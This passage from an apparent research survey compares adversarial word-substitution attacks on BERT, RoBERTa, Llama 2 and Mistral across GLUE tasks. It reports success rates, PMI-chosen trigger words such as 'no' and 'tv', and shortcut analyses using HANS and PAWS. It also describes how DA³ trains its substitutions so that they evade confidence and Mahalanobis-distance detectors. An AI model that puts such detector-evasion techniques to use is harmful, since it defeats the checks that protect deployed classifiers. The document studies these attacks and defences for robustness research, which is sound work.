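| TextFooler | 95.2%, 95.0% | 96.6%, 94.6% | 97.6%, 93.5% | 98.0%, 93.5% |
| TextBugger | 68.6%, 61.0% | 91.6%, 89.2% | 85.0%, 81.6% | 96.5%, 87.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.9%, 82.0% | 88.5%, 86.8% | 91.3%, 87.0% | 94.0%, 79.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 58.4%, 97.8% | 89.1%, 97.3% | 84.7%, 97.4% | 95.0%, 98.2% |
| A2T | 40.3%, 36.6% | 64.8%, 45.7% | 74.8%, 76.8% | 88.1%, 78.3% |
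| DA³ | 77.2%, 94.9% | 99.2%, 99.5% | 96.6%, 92.6% | 98.5%, 90.8% |

TextFooler succeeds too often to show differences between the tasks. It failed on only 39 of the 806 SST-2 texts and 4 of the 201 RTE texts that BERT had classified correctly. Against RoBERTa, its four success rates are within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

The tasks differ much more clearly under A2T, a 2021 attack that uses gradients to rank words and replaces them with close synonyms, under tighter limits than TextFooler's. On BERT, its success rate rises from 40% on SST-2 to 65% on MRPC, 75% on CoLA and 88% on RTE. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, even though RTE's rate is based on only 201 pairs and could be off by four or five points either way.

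Under A2T, the tasks rank in the same order on RoBERTa as on BERT, though CoLA and RTE are nearly tied on RoBERTa. The order changes more between models under other attacks. DeepWordBug flipped RTE predictions most often on BERT and least often on RoBERTa, although RTE's rate on RoBERTa is too close to SST-2's to say which is lower. TextBugger's rate was highest on RTE for BERT and on MRPC for RoBERTa. SST-2 had the lowest rate under all six attacks on BERT, but under only two on RoBERTa.

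The results seem to come from one fine-tuned model per task, although Dodge and colleagues found that repeated training runs on the smaller datasets can give very different classifiers. The published rates also combine the two directions of label change.

A high attack success rate on a task doesn't necessarily mean that the edits are large. On BERT, A2T changed an average of 4.4% of the words in RTE pairs, 6.2% in MRPC pairs, 11.1% in SST-2 texts and 19.0% in CoLA sentences. Much of this difference comes from text length.

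### Which altered texts a detector would catch

An attacker may also need to get past a program that looks for altered text. Wang and colleagues tested two simple detectors. One flags a text if the model's highest class probability is unusually low. The other flags a text whose embedding x is far from those of the training texts, using the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ]

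Here μ is the average training embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training embeddings vary. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where they vary little. If each embedding were a single number, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a text with an embedding of 16 would have a distance of 3.

The team used the training data to set thresholds at which the detectors would seldom flag ordinary text. The paper calls this a 99% false positive rate, which would mean flagging almost all ordinary text. The 99% is presumably the share of training texts that pass.

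An attack then counts as an undetected success only if it flips the label and the detector misses it:

Undetected success rate = success rate × (1 − share of successes flagged)

The table shows how much this changes TextFooler's results.

| Victim and measure | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all successes | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| BERT, missed by the confidence detector | 53.5% | 58.4% | 95.6% | 68.7% |
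| BERT, missed by the distance detector | 91.9% | 91.6% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| RoBERTa, all successes | 95.0% | 94.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa, missed by the confidence detector | 73.3% | 35.5% | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| RoBERTa, missed by the distance detector | 92.9% | 94.6% | 89.2% | 87.6% |

On BERT, the confidence detector flagged 44% of successful attacks on SST-2 and 40% on MRPC, but only 2% on CoLA. The gap between the tasks grew from three points to 42.

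With the confidence detector, CoLA had the highest undetected success rate for all six attacks on both models. The lowest rate was always on SST-2 for BERT and on MRPC for RoBERTa. This ranking is much more consistent than the one without a detector.

CoLA's position has at least two possible explanations. The CoLA models may have had low confidence on many ordinary sentences, in which case the threshold had to be low. Or the new labels may have been correct for the altered sentences, which could explain the models' confidence in them. In all three CoLA examples that the paper prints, the model's answer changed from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and one of the altered sentences, "The car was amounted by John to Maine", is indeed unacceptable.

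The distance detector caught few of TextFooler's texts, except on RTE with BERT. On BERT, it flagged about 71% of A2T's successes on both SST-2 and RTE, but on RoBERTa it flagged only about 2% on SST-2 and 1% on RTE. The high rates on BERT are strange because A2T generally made smaller edits than TextFooler, so its texts should not have been so much easier to catch. The paper doesn't explain these results.

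### How DA³ tries to avoid detection

DA³ trains its word-proposing model to produce altered texts that resemble ordinary ones by both measures. It starts with a copy of the victim's base model and adds LoRA parameters, a small set of extra weights that it can train while the rest stay frozen. Training works as follows:

1. The model with the extra weights processes a text by masked-word prediction and produces altered embeddings.
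2. The frozen classifier computes the probabilities of the correct label y and the wrong label z for those embeddings.
3. The training adjusts the extra weights to reduce the sum of two losses.

The first loss, for a single text, is

exp(P(y)) / [exp(P(y)) + exp(P(z))]

The first loss falls as the model grows more confident in the wrong label, from 0.475 when P(z) is 0.55 to 0.289 when P(z) is 0.95. The second loss is the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance. To attack a text, DA³ ranks the words by importance as BERT-Attack does, masks them one at a time and tries the trained model's proposed replacements until the label flips. It may change up to 40% of the tokens.

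The first loss made a large difference only on SST-2. Without it, DA³ flipped 98.3% of BERT's correct SST-2 answers, but the confidence detector caught 52% of those successes. Adding the loss lowered the success rate to 77.2% and raised the undetected rate from 47.3% to 54.2%. On the other three tasks, the undetected rate rose by less than two points. DA³'s low success rate on SST-2 in the first table therefore results partly from avoiding the detector, so it is weak evidence that SST-2 is hard to flip. A simpler loss, which only raised the probability of the wrong label, did better on SST-2 by both measures, with 80.9% success and 63.0% undetected.

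Three human judges rated 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of SST-2 and MRPC, but none from CoLA or RTE. On SST-2, their majority label matched the official one for 74% of the original texts and 68% of the altered ones. On MRPC, it matched for 76% and 68%. These drops amount to three texts on SST-2 and four on MRPC, so most of the disagreement with the official labels existed before the attack.

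### The same texts on Llama 2 and Mistral

Wang and colleagues also tested the texts altered to fool BERT on two prompted models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the resulting success rates, averaged over five prompts.

| Victim and task | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | A2T | DA³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SST-2 | 89.9% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 29.4% |
| Llama 2, MRPC | 67.9% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
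| Llama 2, CoLA | 71.0% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 45.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2, RTE | 57.8% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 89.2% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 14.1% | 33.7% |
| Mistral, MRPC | 79.3% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 26.5% | 35.3% |
| Mistral, CoLA | 79.4% | 66.2% | 59.0% | 56.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral, RTE | 80.9% | 24.4% | 6.3% | 32.1% | 36.0% |

TextFooler gives the fairest comparison between tasks because it fooled BERT on nearly every text. A2T fooled BERT on only 40% of SST-2 texts, which may explain some of its low transfer rate there. Mistral also gives a better comparison than Llama 2, whose clean accuracy on RTE and MRPC was close to what it would have scored by always giving the same answer.

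On Mistral, TextFooler's texts flipped two thirds of the correct answers on CoLA and about a quarter on SST-2, MRPC and RTE, with no clear difference between those three. RTE was the easiest task for A2T to flip on BERT, but the altered RTE pairs did not transfer unusually well.

One possible reason for the CoLA rates is that the prompts asked about grammar, with instructions such as "Check the grammar of the following sentence." A model might reasonably reject a misspelled sentence in response. DeepWordBug's misspellings flipped about 60% of correct answers on CoLA, compared with 4% to 13% on the other tasks.

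The accuracies fit this explanation. TextFooler's texts reduced accuracy on CoLA to 32.0% for Llama 2 and 27.8% for Mistral, close to the 30.9% that answering "unacceptable" every time would score. The models may have called nearly every altered sentence unacceptable, and they may have been right about many of them.

### QQP without access to the victim

The DA³ experiments used MRPC as their paraphrase task, so comparisons of QQP with the other tasks have to come from other studies. Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021) compared QQP with SST-2 and MNLI in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, using an attack that generates altered texts without querying the victim model.

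The attack first trains a separate small network on fewer than 10,000 examples of the task and uses its attention weights to find the important words. It replaces up to three of them with synonyms in 600 random combinations. It then keeps the most fluent versions and, from those, the 20 closest in meaning to the original. An attacker can use the same 20 texts against any victim model.

The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points. "Any of 20" counts an input as an error if the model misclassifies at least one of its altered versions, while "average" is the mean over all the versions.

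| Victim and attack | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 6.0 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| BERT, any of 20 | 23.6 | 29.9 | 56.7 |
| XLNet, any of 20 | 22.9 | 32.7 | 56.4 |
| XLNet, any of 20, random words replaced | 14.2 | 20.5 | 43.9 |
| LSTM, any of 20 | 22.4 | 23.2 | 42.8 |
| BERT, TextFooler limited to 20 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 26.6 |

BERT's clean accuracy was 92.1% on SST-2, 90.5% on QQP and 82.7% on MNLI. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy gives approximate success rates of 26%, 33% and 69% for the any-of-20 attack. QQP predictions were thus somewhat easier to flip than SST-2 predictions, and MNLI predictions were far easier to flip than either. The order was the same when the attack replaced random words, so the order did not depend on how the attack chose words.

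The size of the gap between tasks depended on the attack. With the same limit of 20, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on QQP by more than four times as much as on SST-2. On the LSTM, which also used attention and pretrained word representations, the drops on QQP and SST-2 were almost equal.

These edits can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction. In the paper's SST-2 example, "This is so bad." becomes "This is so wicked.", and every victim model switches from negative to positive. Some readers would also label the new sentence positive, since "wicked" can be slang for excellent.

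### Success rates while building AdvGLUE

To build AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on BERT and RoBERTa models for each of its tasks. Before filtering, the attacks had the lowest success rate on QQP.

| Attack | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 75.7% | 48.6% | 61.5% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 85.9% | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| SememePSO | 89.1% | 76.7% | 45.9% | 78.5% |
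| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 72.1% | 43.7% | 65.0% |
| CompAttack | 31.9% | 73.4% | 49.3% | 68.6% |
| T3 | 97.7% | 92.4% | 48.2% | 91.2% |
| SCPN | 65.4% | 88.5% | 44.4% | 87.7% |
| AdvFever | 0.6% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Average | 63.5% | 71.4% | 42.3% | 65.5% |

QQP had the lowest rate for six of the eight attacks, and its rates hardly varied except under AdvFever. SST-2's rates varied widely. It was the easiest of the four tasks to attack with TextFooler and the hardest with BERT-Attack, so its average depends on which attacks the team included. This explains how QQP can rank above SST-2 in the 2021 study by Chauhan and colleagues and below it here.

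Attack settings also affect the results. TextFooler flipped 76% of RTE labels here and at least 93% in the DA³ experiments. AdvGLUE used a stricter word-similarity threshold for SST-2 (0.8) than for the other tasks (0.7), yet SST-2 still had the highest rate.

QQP still had the lowest success rate after filtering. The success rate, counting only the altered texts that passed all the team's checks, was 6.9% on RTE, 6.5% on SST-2, 3.8% on MNLI and 2.0% on QQP.

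### Scores on the finished AdvGLUE

The finished AdvGLUE collection contains texts that had already fooled other models, plus some hand-written ones, so a model's score on it instead reflects how well attacks that worked on other models transfer to it. The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary GLUE data, then on AdvGLUE's hidden test set. The models date from 2018 to 2020.

| Model | SST-2 | RTE | QQP | MNLI, matched |
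|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 93.2%, 33.0% | 69.0%, 40.5% | 90.7%, 37.9% | 85.8%, 28.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.0%, 58.5% | 86.6%, 45.4% | 92.0%, 57.1% | 89.7%, 50.8% |
| T5-large | 95.5%, 60.6% | 84.1%, 62.8% | 90.8%, 63.0% | 89.0%, 48.4% |
| ALBERT-XXL | 95.2%, 66.8% | 88.5%, 73.0% | 92.3%, 56.4% | 89.3%, 51.8% |
| ELECTRA-large | 97.1%, 58.6% | 90.3%, 23.0% | 92.6%, 61.4% | 90.7%, 14.6% |
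| DeBERTa-large | 96.3%, 57.9% | 90.3%, 78.9% | 92.3%, 60.4% | 91.0%, 58.4% |

Across the six models, accuracy fell by an average of 47 points on MNLI, 40 on SST-2, 36 on QQP and 31 on RTE. The drop on RTE ranged from 11 points for DeBERTa to 67 for ELECTRA.

Always choosing the most common label in AdvGLUE would score 58.5% on SST-2, 59.5% on RTE and 70.4% on QQP. No model reached this baseline on QQP. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa were all within a point of the SST-2 baseline. Relative to these baselines, scores were weakest on QQP, although it was the hardest task to attack while the team was building the collection. Few attacks on QQP succeeded, but the ones that survived filtering also fooled other models.

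For QQP, the paper reports both accuracy and F1, which together with the label counts show whether a model erred more on duplicates or on other pairs. BERT-large had an accuracy of 37.9% and an F1 of 16.6%. With 125 duplicates and 297 other pairs, those scores are possible only if it classified 26 duplicates (21%) and 134 other pairs (45%) correctly. T5 got 78% of the duplicates and 57% of the other pairs right. Four of the six models did worse on duplicates, DeBERTa did about equally well on both, and only T5 did clearly better on duplicates, so the same texts can push different models toward different kinds of error.

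AdvGLUE scores are a poor basis for ranking tasks because each task contains a different mix of attacks. Misspellings make up 36% of the QQP test set and 14% of the SST-2 and RTE sets. Texts with an irrelevant phrase or web address added make up more than a fifth of each of the other sets, but QQP has none. About a fifth of the MNLI set is hand-written.

### AdvGLUE++ and newer models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) extended the collection into AdvGLUE++. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used AdvGLUE++ in *Decomposed Trust* to test Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from ordinary to altered texts.

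| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.2 | 63.9 | 33.9 |

Accuracy fell most on QQP for five of the six models. Qwen's accuracy on the altered QQP pairs can't have been above 37%. The order of the tasks was less stable after further training. Fine-tuning the four Llama 2 models on mathematics or programming produced eight models, and in six of them accuracy fell most on SST-2.

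The base version of Llama 2 7B lost only 0.1 points of accuracy on SST-2, perhaps because it was already near chance without the attack. Low starting accuracy could also undermine the paper's conclusion that compressing a model generally makes it more robust. Heavy compression cut Qwen 2.5 7B's drop in accuracy on QQP from 63.4 points to 0.02, but the results don't include the compressed model's accuracy without the attack. It may have resisted the attack or already been unable to do the task.

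Newer tests use some of the same tasks, but none of those described here covers CoLA. *aiXamine* (2025) includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts, with SST-2, QQP and RTE among the tasks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) prompts a language model to rewrite SST-2, QQP and MNLI texts so that they confuse a classifier but keep their labels. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports AdvGLUE++ results only as an average over six tasks, so its results can't be used to rank the tasks.

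Small samples make it hard to compare tasks. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), for example, used AdvGLUE's public development set because the test set is hidden. That set has only 81 RTE pairs and 78 QQP pairs. At 60% accuracy, sampling error alone is about 11 points either way on each task, so a moderate difference between the two may be due to chance.

### The rankings side by side

The table ranks the tasks from the easiest labels to flip to the hardest, with one main measurement per study. All the victim models date from 2024 or earlier. The attacks edit the text being classified, except in the PromptBench row, where they edit the instruction.

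No ranking of the tasks holds in every study. RTE is the easiest task to flip in both studies of fine-tuned models that include it, and the hardest in both studies of prompted models. CoLA is easier to flip than SST-2 in both studies that cover it. MNLI is easier to flip than SST-2 in three of four studies, but it is the only task here with two wrong labels, either of which counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

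| Study | Victim and measurement | Easiest to hardest to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *DA³* | BERT, A2T success rate | RTE (88%), CoLA (75%), MRPC (65%), SST-2 (40%) |
| Chauhan and colleagues | BERT, approximate success rate with 20 altered versions | MNLI (69%), QQP (33%), SST-2 (26%) |
| Wang and colleagues, AdvGLUE | BERT and RoBERTa, average success rate of eight attacks | RTE (71%), MNLI (66%), SST-2 (63%), QQP (42%) |
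| Asante and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, fall in accuracy on AdvGLUE++ | QQP (63 points), MNLI (24), SST-2 (22) |
| PromptAttack | GPT-3.5, success rate after filtering | SST-2 (56%), MNLI (44%), QQP (37%), RTE (34%) |
| PromptBench | ChatGPT, average performance drop rate | CoLA (0.21), SST-2 (0.17), QQP (0.16), RTE (0.09) |

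## Why some tasks are easier to flip than others

A label flips when an edit lowers the margin below zero. Suppose an attack can reduce the raw-score margin of any text by up to 2 points. It would flip three of five correctly labelled texts with margins of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 4, but only one of five with margins of 1, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. A task can be easy to flip because the model's margins are small or because a small edit changes its scores a lot. Scarce training data and uneven label shares may cause small margins. Edits have a larger effect when the model relies on a shortcut, which is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, if the model relies mainly on one word, an attacker only has to change that word.

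### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy roughly indicates the size of a model's margins, since a model that makes many mistakes probably gets many other texts right by only a small margin. In the *DA³* experiments by Wang and colleagues, the lower a task's clean accuracy, the more often A2T, an attack that allows only close synonyms, succeeded on both models.

| Task | Training examples | BERT: clean accuracy | BERT: A2T success | RoBERTa: clean accuracy | RoBERTa: A2T success |
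|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 92.4% | 40.3% | 94.0% | 36.6% |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 87.7% | 64.8% | 91.2% | 45.7% |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 81.2% | 74.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 72.6% | 88.1% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

Four tasks are too few to show much about the link between accuracy and attack success. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so an unrelated ranking would match this one about 4% of the time. RoBERTa adds little evidence, because its accuracies put the tasks in the same order as BERT's, and other properties of the tasks, such as text length, are the same for both models. A2T is also the most favorable case. Across all six attacks and both models, success rates rank the tasks in exactly the reverse order of accuracy in four of the 12 comparisons.

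The match also depends on using raw accuracy. BERT is more accurate than always choosing the most common label, by 41 points on SST-2, 20 on RTE, 19 on MRPC and 12 on CoLA. By that measure CoLA should be the easiest task to flip, but A2T flipped RTE more often.

Results from other models are mixed on whether tasks with lower clean accuracy are easier to flip. In the study by Chauhan and colleagues, BERT was most accurate on SST-2, then QQP, then MNLI, and the attack success rate rose in the same order. But Mistral 7B had almost the same clean accuracy on CoLA, RTE and MRPC, and TextFooler's texts flipped far more of its correct answers on CoLA than on the other two.

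*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) allows a wider comparison. They fine-tuned 13 models from three families (T5, OPT and Llama) on five tasks, including SST-2 and MRPC. Their white-box attack uses gradients to find an influential word, replaces it with the similar word that moves the text's embedding furthest along the gradient, and repeats.

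On nine of the 13 models, attacks succeeded more often on whichever task, SST-2 or MRPC, had the lower clean accuracy. For example, the T5 model with 770 million parameters was the only T5 model that was less accurate on SST-2 than on MRPC, and the only one whose SST-2 labels flipped more often than its MRPC labels.

Accuracy is a reasonable guide to which tasks flip easily on smaller and older models, but a poor one on the largest OPT model and both Llama models. Of the five tasks, these three models were least accurate on MRPC (92% to 93%) and most accurate on DBpedia (99%), a topic dataset with 14 classes. Yet attacks succeeded least often on MRPC (11% to 12%) and most often on DBpedia (20% to 27%). DBpedia's 13 wrong labels may explain its high rates, but the number of labels can't explain why SST-2 also flipped more often than MRPC on all three models, since both have only one wrong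 label.

### Training-set size

If more training data gave a model wider margins, SST-2 would be the hardest of the four *DA³* tasks to flip, followed by CoLA, MRPC and RTE. The TextBugger and BERT-Attack attacks produced this order on BERT.

This ranking differs from the accuracy ranking only in the order of CoLA and MRPC. CoLA has more than twice as much training data as MRPC but lower accuracy. Each had the higher success rate in six of the 12 comparisons, so the *DA³* results can't show which explanation is better.

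Results on the larger datasets count against training-set size as an explanation. If more training data made a task harder to flip, MNLI and QQP should both be harder than SST-2, since each has more than five times as much. Chauhan and colleagues found both easier. MNLI's third label may account for some of the difference, but QQP has only two labels, as SST-2 does. The attacks used to build AdvGLUE fit the explanation on QQP, where they succeeded least often, but not on MNLI, which they flipped slightly more often than SST-2. Training the same model on samples of different sizes from one task would be a fairer test than comparing tasks that differ in many other ways.

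### Label shares

A model that is unsure may fall back on the commoner label, which would make attacks in that direction easier. Bayes' rule gives the expected size of the effect. For two labels a and b, the raw-score difference of a perfectly calibrated model is

log [P(a | text) / P(b | text)] = log [P(text | a) / P(text | b)] + log [share of a / share of b]

The last term favours "acceptable" by 0.87 on CoLA, "equivalent" by 0.73 on MRPC, "not duplicate" by 0.54 on QQP and "positive" by 0.23 on SST-2. On RTE it is almost zero. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2, so label shares should decide the outcome only for texts already fairly close to the decision boundary.

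Attacks with loose limits can overwhelm an effect of this size. On CoLA, TextFooler left BERT with only 20 of its 847 correct answers. At least 126 of those 847 sentences were unacceptable, because the validation set has only 721 acceptable ones. Even if all 20 remaining correct answers were for unacceptable sentences, the attack flipped at least 84% of the unacceptable sentences BERT had classified correctly. The same reasoning gives at least 96% for acceptable sentences.

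Shi and Huang (2019) attacked QQP and MRPC with the same method in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*. Pairs with the same meaning are the minority in QQP but the majority in MRPC, so comparing the two datasets is a useful test of whether models flip more easily towards the more common label. If they do, the easier direction should differ between the datasets.

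The attack changes both sentences in a pair. If they mean the same thing, it replaces a word they share with the same new word in both. Pairs with different meanings were made by combining the first sentence of one pair with the second sentence of another, and the attack inserted the same new word into both sentences. The edits change what the sentences mean but should leave the pair's label unchanged.

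The attack takes new words from BERT's masked-word predictions. It ranks each word by the product of its probabilities in the two sentences, so a word with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 ranks above one with 0.10 and 0.02. It then keeps the replacements that most reduce the victim model's score for the correct label.

The table shows the results against BERT on 1,000 pairs from each dataset, half with each label. The success rates are approximate because they are calculated from the two accuracies.

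| Correct label | Share of GLUE training set | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, duplicate | 37% | 89.0% | 33.4% | 62% |
| QQP, not duplicate | 63% | 99.6% | 14.8% | 85% |
| MRPC, equivalent | 67% | 94.0% | 45.6% | 51% |
| MRPC, not equivalent | 33% | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |

On both datasets, the attack made BERT mistake non-paraphrases for paraphrases more easily than the reverse. Two older models showed the same pattern. Label frequency can't explain this on QQP, where "duplicate" is the rarer label. It may have some influence, though, because the gap between the two directions is twice as large on MRPC, where "equivalent" is the more common label. BERT also favoured "equivalent" on ordinary MRPC pairs, labelling 93.2% of equivalent pairs correctly but only 66.4% of the others.

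### Single words in SST-2 and CoLA

Most SST-2 training items are phrases, often only a few words long, so a model can learn a lot by linking single words to labels. Some of these links are legitimate, such as "dreadful" with "negative", but others are coincidences in the training data.

Li and colleagues, in their 2021 study of universal triggers, looked for such accidents by using pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

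PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

PMI is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. Suppose a label covers half of the training items and a word appears in 12 items, 11 of them with that label. Its PMI is log(0.917 / 0.5), or 0.61. A word that appears only once, with that label, scores log 2, or 0.69, although one example is much weaker evidence. The team therefore also reported raw counts.

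The trigger search excluded sentiment words, but many of the words it found were still closely associated with the target label. One trigger word for an LSTM was "appears", and all 11 training items containing it had the target label. For a convolutional network, the search chose the name "Lawrence", and 11 of the 12 items containing it had the target label.

The team then skipped the search and tried five words with high PMI, one at a time. These flipped 10% to 20% of texts for the LSTM and 10% to 50% for the convolutional network, so the label associations were enough to cause some errors. The same words flipped no texts for a small self-attention model, the type of design BERT uses.

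Models also have weaknesses other than shortcuts. Triggers found by search made the same self-attention model mislabel 43% of texts, and 100% when the model used either of two sets of pretrained word vectors. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a sentiment model that reads words as sequences of characters. Adding the string "u^{b" to positive reviews cut its accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%. Film reviews are unlikely to contain that string, so the model probably did not learn to associate it with a label.

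The evidence for a shortcut in CoLA is weaker. About 70% of the training sentences are acceptable, and the BERT acceptability model in *Elephant in the Room* rated jumbled words as very acceptable. This suggests that some models label a sentence acceptable unless they detect particular kinds of error. If so, an attacker could make an unacceptable sentence pass by disguising its error without correcting the grammar.

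A high attack success rate on CoLA may also have nothing to do with shortcuts. A single word can determine whether a sentence is grammatical, so even an accurate model has to change its answer after some one-word edits.

### Negation and word overlap in entailment

In Wallace's experiments on SNLI, single trigger words almost always changed entailment pairs to "contradiction" or "neutral", but rarely changed a pair to "entailment". To explain this, the team ranked every word in the hypotheses by its PMI with each label, with a correction that lowers the scores of rare words.

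All ten trigger words listed for "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile. "Nobody" ranked highest of all, and "cats", "aliens" and "sleeping" were above the 99th. Eight of the ten words for "neutral" were above the 98th percentile. For "entailment", where the attacks mostly failed, only five of the ten were above the 95th, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd.

The team also tested words chosen only for their high PMI with "contradiction". Adding "no" to the start of the hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.5%. Adding "no" may change a sentence's meaning, but adding "tv" doesn't turn an entailment into a contradiction. An attacker could have found both words without access to the model, by counting how often words occur with each label.

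Wallace and colleagues suspected that models predict "entailment" using a different shortcut, the number of words the two sentences share. A fixed trigger can't raise the overlap of every pair, which would explain why it rarely forces that label.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this shortcut directly. They built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The pairs come from 30 templates. Half of them produce real entailments, and half produce pairs that only look like entailments. The templates cover three rules of thumb:

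- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced."
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause inside it. This wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

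The team also counted how many MNLI training pairs that fit each rule had a label supporting it and how many had a label contradicting it. The count for lexical overlap includes the subsequence cases, which include the constituent cases. The accuracies are for a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, where it scored 84%.

| Rule | MNLI pairs supporting it | MNLI pairs contradicting it | BERT on real entailments | BERT on false ones |
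|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" for nearly every pair in HANS. It got none of the pairs right when the subject and object had swapped places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor." People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowdworkers were about equally accurate on pairs with entailment (75%) and without it (77%), so they were not relying on the same rules as BERT. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" before training, which gives the same two labels as RTE, made little difference to the models' scores.

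Even the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule gave BERT little training signal against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning another shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction. A large training set may not help when so few of its pairs contradict the rule. MNLI has almost 400,000 pairs, but fewer than 300 of them do.

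This suggests that replacing a shared word in one sentence should help an attacker turn "entailment" into "not entailment", while the reverse requires more overlap. Per-input attacks can apparently succeed in both directions anyway. TextFooler left BERT with only four of its 201 correct answers on RTE. At least 55 of those 201 pairs must have been "not entailment", so the attack flipped at least 93% of them, and an even larger share of the entailment pairs. In the one RTE example in the *DA³* paper, replacing "financial" with "another" in "Oracle sells financial software" removed a shared word, yet BERT's answer changed to "entailment".

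### Shared words in paraphrase

Paraphrase models have a similar weakness. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found only about 1,000 QQP pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these were paraphrases. A model trained on QQP therefore sees few examples of word order changing the meaning.

Their dataset, PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), supplies such examples. A program swaps words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, and a language model picks the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" The swaps usually change the meaning, so the team added paraphrases for the Wikipedia sentences by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The dataset has 108,463 pairs.

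A BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored nearly the same. On these pairs, a word swap works as an attack only from "not duplicate" to "duplicate".

Shi and Huang showed that the overlap can be much smaller. In one of their examples, the questions "How can I get my Gmail account back?" and "What is the best school management software?" have almost nothing in common. After the attack put the words "credit score" into both, BERT classified them as paraphrases, although one was still about how to get something back and the other about which is best.

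If models rely on shared words, that would also explain why different attacks on QQP push them in opposite directions. Shi and Huang's edits add shared words to unrelated questions, and BERT moved towards "duplicate". Most word replacements in AdvGLUE change only one question of a pair, so they tend to remove shared words. Four of the six models tested on it made more errors on duplicates, moving towards "not duplicate". QQP's class balance is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the reversal.

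Shared words don't explain every successful attack, though. When Shi and Huang replaced "purpose of life" with "measure of value" in both questions of a duplicate pair, the overlap stayed the same, but BERT's answer changed from "duplicate" with 99.4% confidence to "not duplicate" with 85.2%. The model may have associated "purpose of life" with duplicates because it is a common topic of duplicate questions on Quora.

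Some of these apparent errors may also be correct answers. Shi and Huang showed people 100 altered pairs per dataset, all of which had fooled BERT. The majority label matched the official one for 79% of the QQP pairs and 88% of the MRPC pairs, compared with 92% and 95% for unaltered pairs. Agreement was lowest, at 70%, on the altered QQP duplicates.

### Retraining on examples that break the shortcut

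If a shortcut causes the errors, training examples that contradict it should reduce them. When these examples resemble ordinary ones but have a different label, they are sometimes called counterfactual data. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP's training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85% without lowering its accuracy on QQP. A simpler model that ignores word order did not learn from the new pairs.

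McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on all three rules, for both real and false entailments, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. BERT could therefore learn to use word order, but the original training data had too few examples that required it.

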